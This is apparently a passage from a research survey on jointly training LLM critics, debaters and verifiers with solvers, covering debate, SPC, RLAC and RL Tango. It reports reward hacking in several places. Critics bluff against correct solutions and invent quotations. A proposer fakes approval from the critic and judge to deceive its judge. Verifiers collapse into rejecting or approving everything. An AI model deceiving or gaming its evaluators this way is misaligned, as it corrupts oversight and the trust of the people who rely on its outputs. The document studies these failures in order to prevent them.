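Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The judge was either the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition questions. In each training step, the models debated each of 64 problems eight times. As in GRPO, the update compared rewards within each group of eight, separately for proposers and critics.

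The researchers also trained two proposers without a critic. They expected the highest accuracy from the one rewarded when its answer matched the answer key, and the lowest from the one rewarded when the judge accepted its solution, since a proposer can exploit a weak judge's mistakes.

Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate protocols ended up between the two baselines, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen judge, all four runs performed about equally well. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

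Meanwhile the critics became less honest. They learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by calling a correct one incomplete or no proof at all. In the four-turn protocol, they learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack the solution in the closing statement. With the Llama judge, four-turn verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. With the Qwen judge, the same decline was slower and less severe.

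### Why the critic bluffs and the proposer still learns

Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and let the critic speak last.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the first incentive is. Suppose the proposer is right 80% of the time and the judge always accepts a valid objection. A critic that objects only to wrong solutions wins 20% of its debates. If it also bluffs by attacking correct solutions, and the judge believes a quarter of those attacks, it wins 40%. When the proposer's accuracy rises to 90%, the honest critic wins only 10% of its debates and the bluffing critic wins 32.5%. As the proposer improves, bluffing accounts for a larger share of the second critic's wins.

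Speaking last makes bluffing safer, since the proposer can't answer a false objection that appears only in the final turn.

The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected many of its correct solutions, because training compares solutions within each group of eight. If the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, a right solution still gets a higher reward on average, and subtracting the group's mean removes the effect of the judge's general harshness. But the harshness weakens the training signal. At those rates, the judge would reject every solution in a group of four right and four wrong about 61% of the time, and the proposer would learn nothing from that group. Learning would stop entirely if the critic became so persuasive that the judge accepted right and wrong solutions equally often.

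Wells and colleagues suggest changing the rules to penalize the critic heavily when the proposer shows that an objection is unfounded, or to have both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would make the game robust or whether critics would find a new trick each time. A more radical change is to reward both models for a correct final answer, as in MAPoRL's cooperative discussion training.

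The results are preliminary. The published curves show a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the judge-only baseline's prompts. They also ran too few ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, and didn't test a frozen critic or remove the instruction to seek the truth from the debaters' prompts. Their comparison suggests that adding a trained critic helped when the judge was weak, but it can't show whether training the critic mattered.

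### A larger experiment with shorter critiques

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the AIME competition, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

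One model played both roles. For each solution, the researchers sampled eight verdicts from the judge. The proposer's reward was r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. When they trained the critic, they sampled several critiques of the same solution. In Wells and colleagues' setup, each critic in a group faced a different solution, so its reward depended more on luck.

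They also limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that in debate training the players will exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrain them.

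| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Proposer and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone, rewarded by the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two baselines. After the peak, the judge-only proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas accuracy under debate stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when the peak has passed.

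The proposer trained with only a judge learned to deceive it. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the solver must count the possible typing orders for the rest of the day. The proposer answered 128, but the correct answer is 704. It added fake reviews to its solution in which the critic and the judge approved of the reasoning, and the real judge accepted it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The proposer trained through debate didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

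There are reasons to discount the numbers somewhat. The debate result pools four runs with different word limits and prompts, the judge-only result pools three, and the answer-key result comes from one. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics are overconfident because they treat several solutions to the same problem as independent. More seriously, the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training alone would delay the exploitation of the judge. Tests between earlier and later versions of the players count against this being the whole explanation, because they suggest that both players had largely stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. A judge-only run at the lower learning rate would have settled whether slower training explains the difference.

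Kenton and colleagues think their results differ from Wells and colleagues' mainly because the two experiments used different problems. Qwen could already solve most of MATH, and they suspect this is why Wells and colleagues capped its reasoning at 768 tokens (word fragments). But the experiments also used different models, judges and limits on the critic, so comparing them doesn't establish the cause.

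### How strong the judge has to be

Kenton and colleagues then weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. A proposer trained with only this judge quickly learned to exploit it, and accuracy fell. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the proposer give a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as in ordinary debate before the standard judge, where a rebuttal had not helped.

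The debaters also behaved worse with the weakened judge. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. In its rebuttals, the proposer made accusations and wrote in capital letters. The extra turn still helped, perhaps because the judge went back to checking mathematical details.

Debate probably doesn't help if the judge is too weak. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate between existing models without training them. Debate beat a one-sided consultant only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

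### Does the critic need training?

Debate differs from a lone proposer in that it adds a critic and also trains it. Using a frozen critic would separate the effects of these two changes. Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs and report that it did no better than the judge-only baseline. They conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential, but they give no figures for these runs, so the size of the difference is unknown.

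In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result using a substitute for training that takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, then 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pair of solution and critique. The researchers could then strengthen each role separately, simulating a better proposer by picking the highest-scoring of several solutions and a better critic by picking the critique that lowered a solution's score most.

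Strengthening only the proposer made its programs and proofs more likely to convince the judge but less likely to be correct. Adding an ordinary critic largely prevented this for both programs and proofs. Strengthening the critic as well made no significant difference to the proposer's accuracy. If the same held in real training, a developer could keep the critic frozen and avoid teaching it to bluff.

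Arcadia Alignment's result may well not hold under real training. The method picks the best output separately for each problem, so a proposer never learns a trick that works on all of them. Kenton and colleagues found that real training does teach such tricks. When they cut the training data to a fifth, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. A frozen critic is most at risk from a proposer that has had thousands of problems to learn the critic's blind spots. Arcadia Alignment's estimates also become noisier as the critic gets stronger, so they could have missed a small benefit.

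Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic alone, with a frozen proposer and rewards based on the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to give useful feedback, or too hard to change. These runs measured the critic's reward, not a proposer's accuracy, so they don't supply the missing critic-only condition for comparison with the full debate.

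### A useful opponent is not a reliable reviewer

Brown-Cohen and Kenton care only about whether debate improves the proposer, not whether anyone should trust the critic afterwards. At deployment they keep only the proposer's opening answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. By this standard the critic may lie, provided that the proposer learns to give correct answers. The sneaky prover in a prover–verifier game is similarly an opponent that nobody intends to deploy.

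In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the reward overrode the critic's instructions, which would be a problem for a developer who wanted to keep the critic as a reviewer. They told one version of the critic to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, and another to make the strongest case against every solution. Both ended up attacking and nitpicking in the same way. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

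An objection from a critic that objects to everything carries no information. In the worked example in the first section, such a critic would flag every right answer (f = 1) and every wrong one (d = 1). With the other starting numbers unchanged, final accuracy would be 58%, below the 60% the actor achieves without critique.

Successful objections are not always sound, either. Arcadia Alignment describes a program that uses a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk. In the stronger critique, the critic tests the formula on a small case, where it gives 6, and claims that the right value is 4. The judge was completely convinced. The formula is indeed wrong, but the right value is 5. The critique was still useful for training the proposer, but a programmer who relied on it to fix the formula would have introduced a new error.

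## Self-play critics: learning to find errors planted by an opponent

A debate critic can win with unfounded objections because the judge doesn't know for certain which ones are sound. One way around this is to plant an error in a correct solution by making one step wrong. The error's location is then known, so a program can grade the critic's verdict without a judge.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors at OpenAI to insert subtle bugs by hand into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, and updated that critic twice during the work. People who rated critiques agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to look for, and training on unmodified code produced worse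 critics. The drawback is that planted bugs differ from natural ones. They were harder to spot, and more severe on average, than bugs that reviewers had caught in ChatGPT's ordinary output.

### How SPC plants an error

In Self-Play Critic (SPC), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the contractors with a model called the sneaky generator. Its opponent is a critic that reads a mathematics problem, the solution so far and the latest step, then comments on the step and marks it correct or incorrect. The generator resembles the sneaky prover of Kirchner and colleagues, but it only alters steps that other models have written. It learns only to plant errors, and the models that solve the problems stay frozen. SPC therefore tests joint training of a critic and its opponent, but it can't show whether joint training produces a better actor.

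Both players start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and first learn their roles by imitation. Their training data is built from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of reasoning steps that people have labelled as correct or incorrect. For the generator, GPT-4 took pairs of correct and incorrect steps and wrote out how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one, using five kinds of error such as a miscalculation or a misread condition. For the critic, a small DeepSeek reasoning model wrote long critiques, GPT-4o condensed them, and the researchers kept about 21,800 whose verdicts matched the human labels. This preparation relies on manual step labels, so the claim in the paper's abstract that SPC needs none is true only of the self-play game.

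In the game, a solver model writes a solution that reaches the right answer, and the generator alters one randomly chosen step. In one example, the solver correctly converts the binary number 1011001 to 1121 in base 4, and the generator adds a digit to make it 11121.

An altered step might still be correct, or the solver might recover from it. To check, the program has the same solver finish the solution several times from each version of the step. It accepts the pair only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

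This test is strict but indirect. It rejects real errors that the solver corrects, and it can overestimate how much damage a step does. For instance, if a step leaves the solver with a 20% chance of success, four attempts will still all fail 41% of the time.

### From wins and losses to training data

If the critic catches an accepted error, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed. The generator also gets −1 when its step fails the solver test. The program mixes in unaltered correct steps and counts a false alarm on one as a loss for the critic, which discourages the critic from flagging every step.

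The critic writes four critiques of each planted error. When some are right and some wrong, the update contrasts them on the same input. Without these contrasts, accuracy after the first round was 75.0% instead of 76.8% on ProcessBench, one of the three tests described below. The first round produced 6,400 examples for the critic, half of them wins and half losses. It also produced 6,000 for the generator, split equally among steps that didn't stop the solver, harmful steps that the critic caught, and harmful steps that it missed. Only the missed steps counted as wins for the generator.

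The generator needs both parts of its reward. Chen and colleagues tested this by leaving the steps that hadn't stopped the solver out of training. After one round, only 12.1% of the generator's alterations passed the solver test, compared with 25.4% under the full reward and 21.5% before self-play began. Those that passed also fooled the starting critic less often, 19.6% of the time instead of 32.5%.

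### Evenly matched opponents

The critic improved faster than the generator. After the first round, the trained generator fooled the starting critic 32.5% of the time but the trained critic only 13.2%. When the researchers collected a second batch of games between the two trained players and added it to the first, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. When they matched the trained generator with the starting critic instead, accuracy rose to 77.7%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the uneven match between the trained players led to overfitting, and they draw a comparison to chess, where people improve by playing opponents of similar strength.

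A lopsided game also produces fewer contrasts between right and wrong verdicts on the same step. If the four critiques of a step were independent, a critic that is right 86.8% of the time would give both right and wrong verdicts on 43% of planted errors, compared with 78% for a critic that is right 67.5% of the time.

Balance may be only part of the explanation, though. In the successful run, the researchers retrained the starting critic on its own critiques. The failed run mixed critiques from two versions of the critic, so part of the difference could come from which version's mistakes the critic learned from.

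### Scores round by round

Each of the three tests contains equal numbers of right and wrong steps, so guessing scores 50%. ProcessBench covers solutions by 12 models, the PRM800K test uses steps held back from training, and DeltaBench draws on the much longer reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1. The figures in brackets are the share of right steps that the critic accepted and the share of wrong steps that it caught.

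| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen model | 62.8% | 52.8% (24.1 / 81.6) | 48.2% (21.8 / 74.7) |
| After imitation | 70.8% | 71.0% (67.8 / 74.2) | 54.9% (45.9 / 64.0) |
| After round 1 | 76.8% | 72.8% (59.4 / 86.1) | 58.8% (68.4 / 49.3) |
| After round 2 | 77.7% | 75.8% (74.8 / 76.9) | 60.5% (68.2 / 52.8) |

The final critic beat the DeepSeek model whose critiques it had first imitated, which scored 75.2%, 71.4% and 50.9%. But on DeltaBench it caught fewer errors than it had before the game, and its average rose because it flagged fewer correct steps as wrong. On PRM800K the first round had the opposite effect: the critic caught more errors but also flagged 41% of correct steps. So the game partly changed how readily the critic flags steps, and whether it flagged more or fewer depended on the kind of solution.

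### Guiding other models

Chen and colleagues then used the final critic to guide frozen solvers. The solver writes one step at a time and rewrites any step the critic rejects, up to five times. They also combined this with majority voting, which takes the most common answer from five solutions. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Solver | Alone | With critic | Vote of five | Vote of five with critic |
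|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0% | 54.5% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.0% | 83.0% | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7% | 92.3% | 92.2% | 94.0% |

The critic alone helped about as much as a vote of five, and combining the two worked better than either. The combination uses more computation than voting alone because the critic must check every step and some steps must be rewritten. On the 2024 AIME, voting with the critic raised the Qwen model's score from 16.7% to 23.3%, or two more problems out of 30. The critic without voting slightly lowered the DeepSeek model's score on the same test, from 53.8% to 52.6%.

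The researchers report these results only for the final critic. A critic trained only by imitation might have guided the solvers nearly as well.

### How much the opponent's training adds

No SPC experiment removes the generator or keeps it frozen throughout, but the first round of self-play is close to the frozen condition. In that round, the critic learned from errors planted by a generator that had been trained only by imitation, so freezing the generator would have made no difference. The critic gained 6.9 points on ProcessBench during self-play, and joint training can't explain the 6.0 points that came in the first round.

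Only the second round used a generator that had learned from playing. That round added 0.9 points on ProcessBench, 3.0 on PRM800K and 1.7 on DeltaBench. The ProcessBench gain could be luck, since scores there have a sampling error of about 0.7 points. The second round also doubled the critic's training data, so the gains could have come from more examples rather than a better opponent. Training the critic on a second batch of errors from the starting generator would have tested this.

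Research on software agents offers a closer comparison. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a single model plants bugs in software and learns to repair them. Continued self-play worked better than practising repairs only on bugs from earlier rounds, which suggests that fresh errors help, although this trained a solver rather than a critic. The way the bugs are planted also matters, because with a basic prompt the model drifted towards superficial one-line changes that taught the solver little. *SWE-growth* (2026) uses separate models for planting and repairing, and builds examples for the bug-planting model from tasks that the repairing model has just failed.

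### Misleading critiques as training for the actor

An opponent can also attack right answers. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Critic-Discernment Game, in which an actor solves a problem and then receives a critique without knowing whether it is meant to help or mislead. A helpful critic points out the mistake in a wrong answer, while a misleading critic invents a mistake in a right one. The actor is rewarded for correcting wrong answers and for keeping right ones despite the critique, and all three roles train on the exchanges they win.

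Here the answer producer improves modestly. On MATH500, the first-attempt accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49.4% to 49.0% after one round, then rose to 51.7% after two. Wang and colleagues credit the second-round gain to stronger attacks by the trained misleading critic. But a smaller Qwen model rose from 55.4% to 57.6% and then fell to 56.1%, so a stronger attacker doesn't reliably help.

### RLAC: an outside check on each alleged flaw

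In *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the actor writes a short biography or a program without planting errors, and the critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it. An external validator then checks this claim. If it confirms the flaw, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the actor gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

The aim is to avoid checking everything. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts, and the possible tests of a program have no end. An answer is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, which is the same as meeting the one it is most likely to fail. The game is therefore

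max over actors, min over critics, of E[ R(s, a, c) ]

where s is the task, a is the answer, c is the requirement that the critic picks, and R is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The equivalence assumes a critic that always finds a flaw when there is one, which a real critic won't.

Both models learn through DPO. The actor writes ten versions of each biography, and the critic makes four accusations against each version. The actor learns to prefer versions that pass every check, and the critic learns to prefer accusations that the check confirmed over those it rejected.

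In RLAC, unlike in debate, the critic gets no reward for a persuasive false accusation. For biographies, one program first confirms that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic cited, so the critic can't refute a claim the actor never made. A second program then looks the claim up in Wikipedia. For code, the critic supplies only a test input. The expected output comes from running a reference solution, so the critic can't make that up either.

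One published example involves a function that resizes a drawing. Before training, the critic suggested resizing an empty canvas, which the program handles correctly. After training, it suggested enlarging a canvas with filled pixels, which exposed a bug that erased them.

The check has gaps. It tests the fact the critic flags but not the critic's stated reason, so a critic can earn reward for finding a real mistake and explaining it wrongly. A reference solution may also behave differently from a correct program on inputs the task never specified. Still, the experiment shows that checking matters, because when the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts ended slightly below the untrained model's.

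### Training the critic or keeping it fixed

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, RLAC raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checks every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. To see what training the critic adds, Wu, Zhang and colleagues froze it in a separate experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
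|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

The fixed critic did slightly better on the paper's main measure, but the researchers call this advantage superficial because the actor had learned to state fewer facts. Late in training, about 81% of the claims that the fixed critic disputed were correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic, so the trained critic was still finding real errors. The number of correct facts varied by only about 0.3 across three runs of the full method, so the gap of 3.8 is unlikely to be due to chance. A reader who mainly wants to avoid false statements might still prefer the biographies written with the fixed critic, which contained fewer of them.

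The evidence from code is weaker. Over three rounds, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the actor improved from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the trained one, which amounts to two more problems solved than with the fixed critic. When the researchers repeated the full method with reference solutions from GPT-4o, the actor scored 92.1%, the same as with the fixed critic.

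These experiments compare training the actor alone with training both roles. They don't include a critic trained against a frozen actor, and they don't test the critic as a reviewer after training. The critic would probably need its validator to work as a reviewer, because it is always instructed to find a flaw. When an answer has none, every accusation fails, so DPO has no preferred accusation to learn from and the critic never learns to approve a correct answer.

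## RL Tango: a solver and a step-by-step verifier updated in turn

Unlike RLAC's critic, the verifier in *RL Tango* (2025) can approve a solution as well as reject it. A solver (the actor) writes a mathematics solution in steps. The verifier marks each step as correct or incorrect and then judges the whole solution. The marks' only role is to help set the solver's reward. The solver never receives them as input or revises its work, and after training it answers without the verifier.

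The verifier marks each step because ordinary training with an answer key gives every part of a solution the same credit or blame. If a 12-step solution goes wrong at step 9, the update penalises the first eight steps as heavily as the ninth. Human experts could label each step, but that is expensive, so Tango's verifier has to learn to mark steps from the answer key alone.

### The solver's reward

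The solver started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier as the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics but accepts longer inputs. The solver first learned to write in steps by imitating a larger Llama model's solutions to 113,000 problems, while the verifier skipped this stage. Both were then trained by reinforcement learning on 455,000 problems with known answers.

The solver writes five solutions to each problem. A solution's outcome reward r is 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. If it has K steps, the verifier's mark on step k adds a step reward r_k of +1/K for "correct" or −1/K for "incorrect". With GRPO, the two kinds of reward combine as follows:

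A_out = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

A_step(t) = sum of (r_k − mean of r_k) / (standard deviation of r_k), over all steps k that end at or after token t

A(t) = (1 − α) · A_out + α · A_step(t)

A_out is the usual GRPO advantage. A_step pools the step rewards from all five solutions and credits each token with the rewards for its own step and every later one. The weight α decays from 0.1 to 0.001, so the verifier mainly influences early training. Its mistakes hardly affect the solver's reward by the time the solver might have learned to exploit them.

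For an invented example, take a group of just two solutions with four steps each. The first is right and the verifier approves every step. The second is wrong and the verifier rejects its last two steps. The answer key alone would give every token an advantage of +1 in the right solution and −1 in the wrong one. With α at 0.1, the blended advantages are:

| Step | Right solution | Wrong solution |
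|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.13 | −1.13 |
| 2 | +1.07 | −1.19 |
| 3 | +1.02 | −1.25 |
| 4 | +0.96 | −1.07 |

The heaviest penalty falls on step 3, where the error first appears. The verifier's marks matter more when all five solutions are wrong, because ordinary GRPO gives the solver nothing to learn from in such a group, but Tango's solver can still learn from differences in the marks.

Dividing by K is meant to stop the number of steps from affecting the reward, but it only partly works. Suppose one correct solution has two steps, another has ten, and the verifier approves every step. Each step earns 0.5 in the shorter solution and 0.1 in the longer one, and the mean over all twelve steps is about 0.17. Every step of the longer solution is below average, so A_step at its first token is −4.5, compared with +4.5 for the shorter one. Early in training, this favours shorter solutions even when every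 step is correct.

### The verifier's reward

The verifier receives a reward of 1 if its final verdict agrees with the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format, for instance by commenting on every step. The reward does not depend on whether its step marks are right. *RL Tango* argues that the marks improve anyway, because the verifier writes them before its verdict and training reinforces the reasoning that leads to correct verdicts.

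This incentive is indirect, as a published example shows. The problem is to count the integers for which an expression involving logarithms is a real number. The solver answers 1000, and the verifier correctly rejects the solution. But the verifier's own analysis wrongly excludes 1 and omits the integer 100, giving a count of 899 instead of 901. Its verdict still earns the full point for correctness.

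The two models train in turn, with one verifier update after every three solver updates, because the solver learns more slowly. Before this cycle begins, the verifier trains alone for 40 updates so that it can follow the format and is reasonably accurate when its judgments start to affect the solver's training.

### Why an early verifier rejects everything

At first most of the solver's answers are wrong, so the verifier can do well by rejecting them all. If the solver is right 20% of the time, this makes the verifier right 80% of the time. *RL Tango* reports that, with the ordinary GRPO advantage, the verifier quickly started rejecting every answer, the same collapse that *CoVerRL* describes.

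GRPO also makes the habit hard to break. In a verifier update, the verifier writes five reviews of the same solution, and training favours those with the right verdict. While the verifier can't yet tell right from wrong, wrong solutions push it towards "incorrect" and right ones push it towards "correct". With four wrong solutions for every right one, the push towards "incorrect" is stronger. Once all five reviews of every solution say "incorrect", they earn the same reward for correctness, so their advantages are zero apart from differences in format, even when the solution was right.

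To reduce the imbalance between right and wrong solutions, Tango multiplies the verifier's advantages by a weight that depends on whether the solution was right. Each weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of that kind, smoothed over recent batches. With 200 wrong solutions and 50 right ones, each right solution counts twice as much as a wrong one, which reduces the imbalance from 4:1 to 2:1. If the solver later becomes right most of the time, the rule gives more weight to its wrong solutions.

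A verifier can also collapse in the opposite direction and approve everything. This happened in one experiment in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), where a single model wrote answers and set its own reward by judging them. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400 while the measured reward rose. In Tango, the answer key determines the verifier's reward, so leniency doesn't increase it.

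### Results against the answer key alone

The main comparison pits Tango's solver against the same starting model trained by GRPO on the answer key alone. Both received 200 solver updates.

| Test | Answer key alone | With Tango |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.6% | 81.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 43.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Average | 37.0% | 46.1% |

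*RL Tango* highlights a doubled score on AIME 2025, which is a rise from three right answers to six on a test of only 30 problems. The solver also got two more problems right on AIME 2024 and six more of the 40 on AMC 2023. Because every test has equal weight in the average, these 11 problems account for 6.3 of the 9.1 points gained. The improvements of about 7 points each on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench are better evidence, since those tests are much larger.

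The gain is unlikely to come from one lucky run, because Tango also raised the mathematics average with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, from 37.2% to 46.7% with RLOO and from 37.1% to 46.9% with REINFORCE++. With GRPO, Tango raised the average on four tests outside mathematics, covering logic, code, common sense and tables, from 57.6% to 61.1%.

The comparison is less fair on compute. Besides its 200 solver updates, Tango made about 67 updates to the verifier, a second model of similar size, plus 40 in the warm-up. The verifier also had to review every solution used to train the solver. *RL Tango* reports that the solver matched GRPO's 200-update result in only 60 updates, and calls this a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. With the verifier's updates included, Tango's total is about 120 updates. If every update takes the same compute, the saving is at most 1.7-fold, and the compute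 used to write the reviews reduces it further. Giving the answer-key solver the same total compute, as more updates or more solutions per problem, would have tested whether the verifier was worth the extra compute.

Tango's trained verifier averaged an F1 score of 43.9 on ProcessBench, where F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the verifier's starting model tuned to follow instructions, averaged 32.6, and Skywork-PRM-7B, a specialised verifier of the same size, averaged 42.1. Skywork did better on the two easier parts of the test, but on the two with olympiad-level problems it scored 22.9 and 21.0 against Tango's 37.8 and 36.3. (SPC's ProcessBench scores come from a balanced set of single steps, so they aren't comparable.) The comparison didn't include a verifier trained by Tango's method with a frozen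 solver, so we can't tell from these scores how much the solver's improvement helped.

### PRIME as a baseline

Tango was not the first attempt to update a verifier alongside a solver. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, whose verifier gives every token a numerical reward and writes no analysis. The reward for token y_t is

r(y_t) = β · log( π_v(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) )

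where π_v is the probability that the verifier, itself a language model, assigns to the token after the preceding text, π_ref is the probability under a reference model, and β is a constant. Adding these rewards over a solution gives its total score. After each batch, the verifier trains to give higher totals to solutions that match the answer key. This also sets the rewards for individual tokens, so PRIME needs no step labels either.

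After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming tests, compared with 36.9% for a solver trained on the answer key alone. In *RL Tango*'s own comparison, Tango scored 49.5% on the five mathematics tests after 300 updates and PRIME scored 44.8%. PRIME was rerun for this comparison and did better than its developers had reported, so it doesn't seem to have been handicapped. But 4.0 points of Tango's 4.7-point average lead come from a margin of three problems on AIME 2025 and four on AMC 2023. Tango led by 2.0 points on MATH-500 and 1.6 on OlympiadBench.

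*RL Tango* attributes its lead over PRIME to a verifier that reasons in words and learns by reinforcement. PRIME's verifier does neither, but it also starts from a different model, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The comparison also provides little evidence about joint training, since both systems update their verifier during training.

### Training one role at a time

To separate the roles, *RL Tango* used a much simpler task, joining the last letters of the words in a list. A program can compute the correct result of every step, so the paper could directly measure the accuracy of the verifier's judgments of each step. The solver and verifier both used Qwen2.5-1.5B. After brief training on the format, the models trained on lists of two to ten words and were tested on lists of up to twelve.

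The paper gives the results of the four conditions as curves:

| Roles trained | Solver | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Highest final accuracy | Improved steadily on steps and verdicts |
| Verifier only | Frozen | Improved, then soon reached a plateau |
| Solver only, with a frozen verifier | No progress for 20 updates, then improved, but finished below the solver without a verifier | Frozen |
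| Solver only, no verifier | Second-highest final accuracy | None |

In the third row, the frozen verifier often mismarked steps, and its marks counted most early in training. The solver began to improve as α fell and the answer key became the main signal, but it never fully caught up. Adding a verifier therefore did harm unless the verifier was also trained.

That result applies to a poor verifier, since the frozen one had learned little beyond the format. An obvious fifth condition would have been to train the verifier to its plateau, freeze it, and then train the solver. Without that run, it is unclear whether the solver needed a verifier that kept adapting or just a competent one.

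*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a competent frozen verifier can be enough to help, though it uses feedback differently from Tango. It trained a verifier first, froze it and then trained a solver to revise its answers using the verifier's comments. The solver's first-attempt accuracy rose by about 30% in relative terms after it had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the solver's reward came only from the answer key, so a mistaken comment could mislead a revision but could not itself earn reward, whereas a mistaken mark in Tango can.

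The verifier's plateau is also hard to interpret. The frozen verifier's scores drifted as its solver changed, so each verifier was evidently judging its own partner's solutions. The verifier trained alone judged solutions from a solver that had not improved, while the jointly trained one judged solutions from a better solver. Some of the gap between the verifiers may reflect this difference in solutions. Testing both on the same fixed set would have settled the question.

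The toy task shows that step marks can improve when only the final verdict earns reward, and that bad marks can hold a solver back. But it is a favourable case, because each step depends on one word and a mistake in any step normally makes the final answer wrong, so you can infer a lot about the steps from whether the answer is right. In mathematics, a right answer can follow from a faulty argument, and one early slip can ruin a dozen otherwise sound steps. The size of the benefit may not carry over either, because checking a last letter takes the same skill as finding it.

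Even here, the verifier's final verdict can contradict its marks on individual steps. In one published review of a ten-word problem, it correctly flags wrong letters in the solver's work but then labels the solution correct.

The closest evidence for mathematics itself comes from PRIME. Cui and colleagues trained a verifier in advance on 500,000 extra examples, then either froze it or kept updating it while a 7-billion-parameter solver learned. The frozen verifier was highly accurate at first but gradually lost its ability to tell the solver's right solutions from its wrong ones. The updated verifier became more accurate, and its solver did better. This is a fairer test of freezing than Tango's because the verifier started out competent. More surprisingly, a verifier that began as a copy of the solver and learned only during joint training beat the one trained in advance, even when both were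 updated. Cui and colleagues suspect that the extra examples, which came from other models, were too unlike the solver's own work.

A frozen verifier can do more damage when there is no answer key. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trained a model to produce biomedical text with only a judge's score as reward. With a frozen Claude Haiku judge, the reward kept rising while the outputs collapsed into a narrow, off-topic template. The outputs stayed varied and on topic when the judge was trained alongside the model. That judge was Qwen3-14B, not Claude Haiku, so training the judge may not explain the whole difference.

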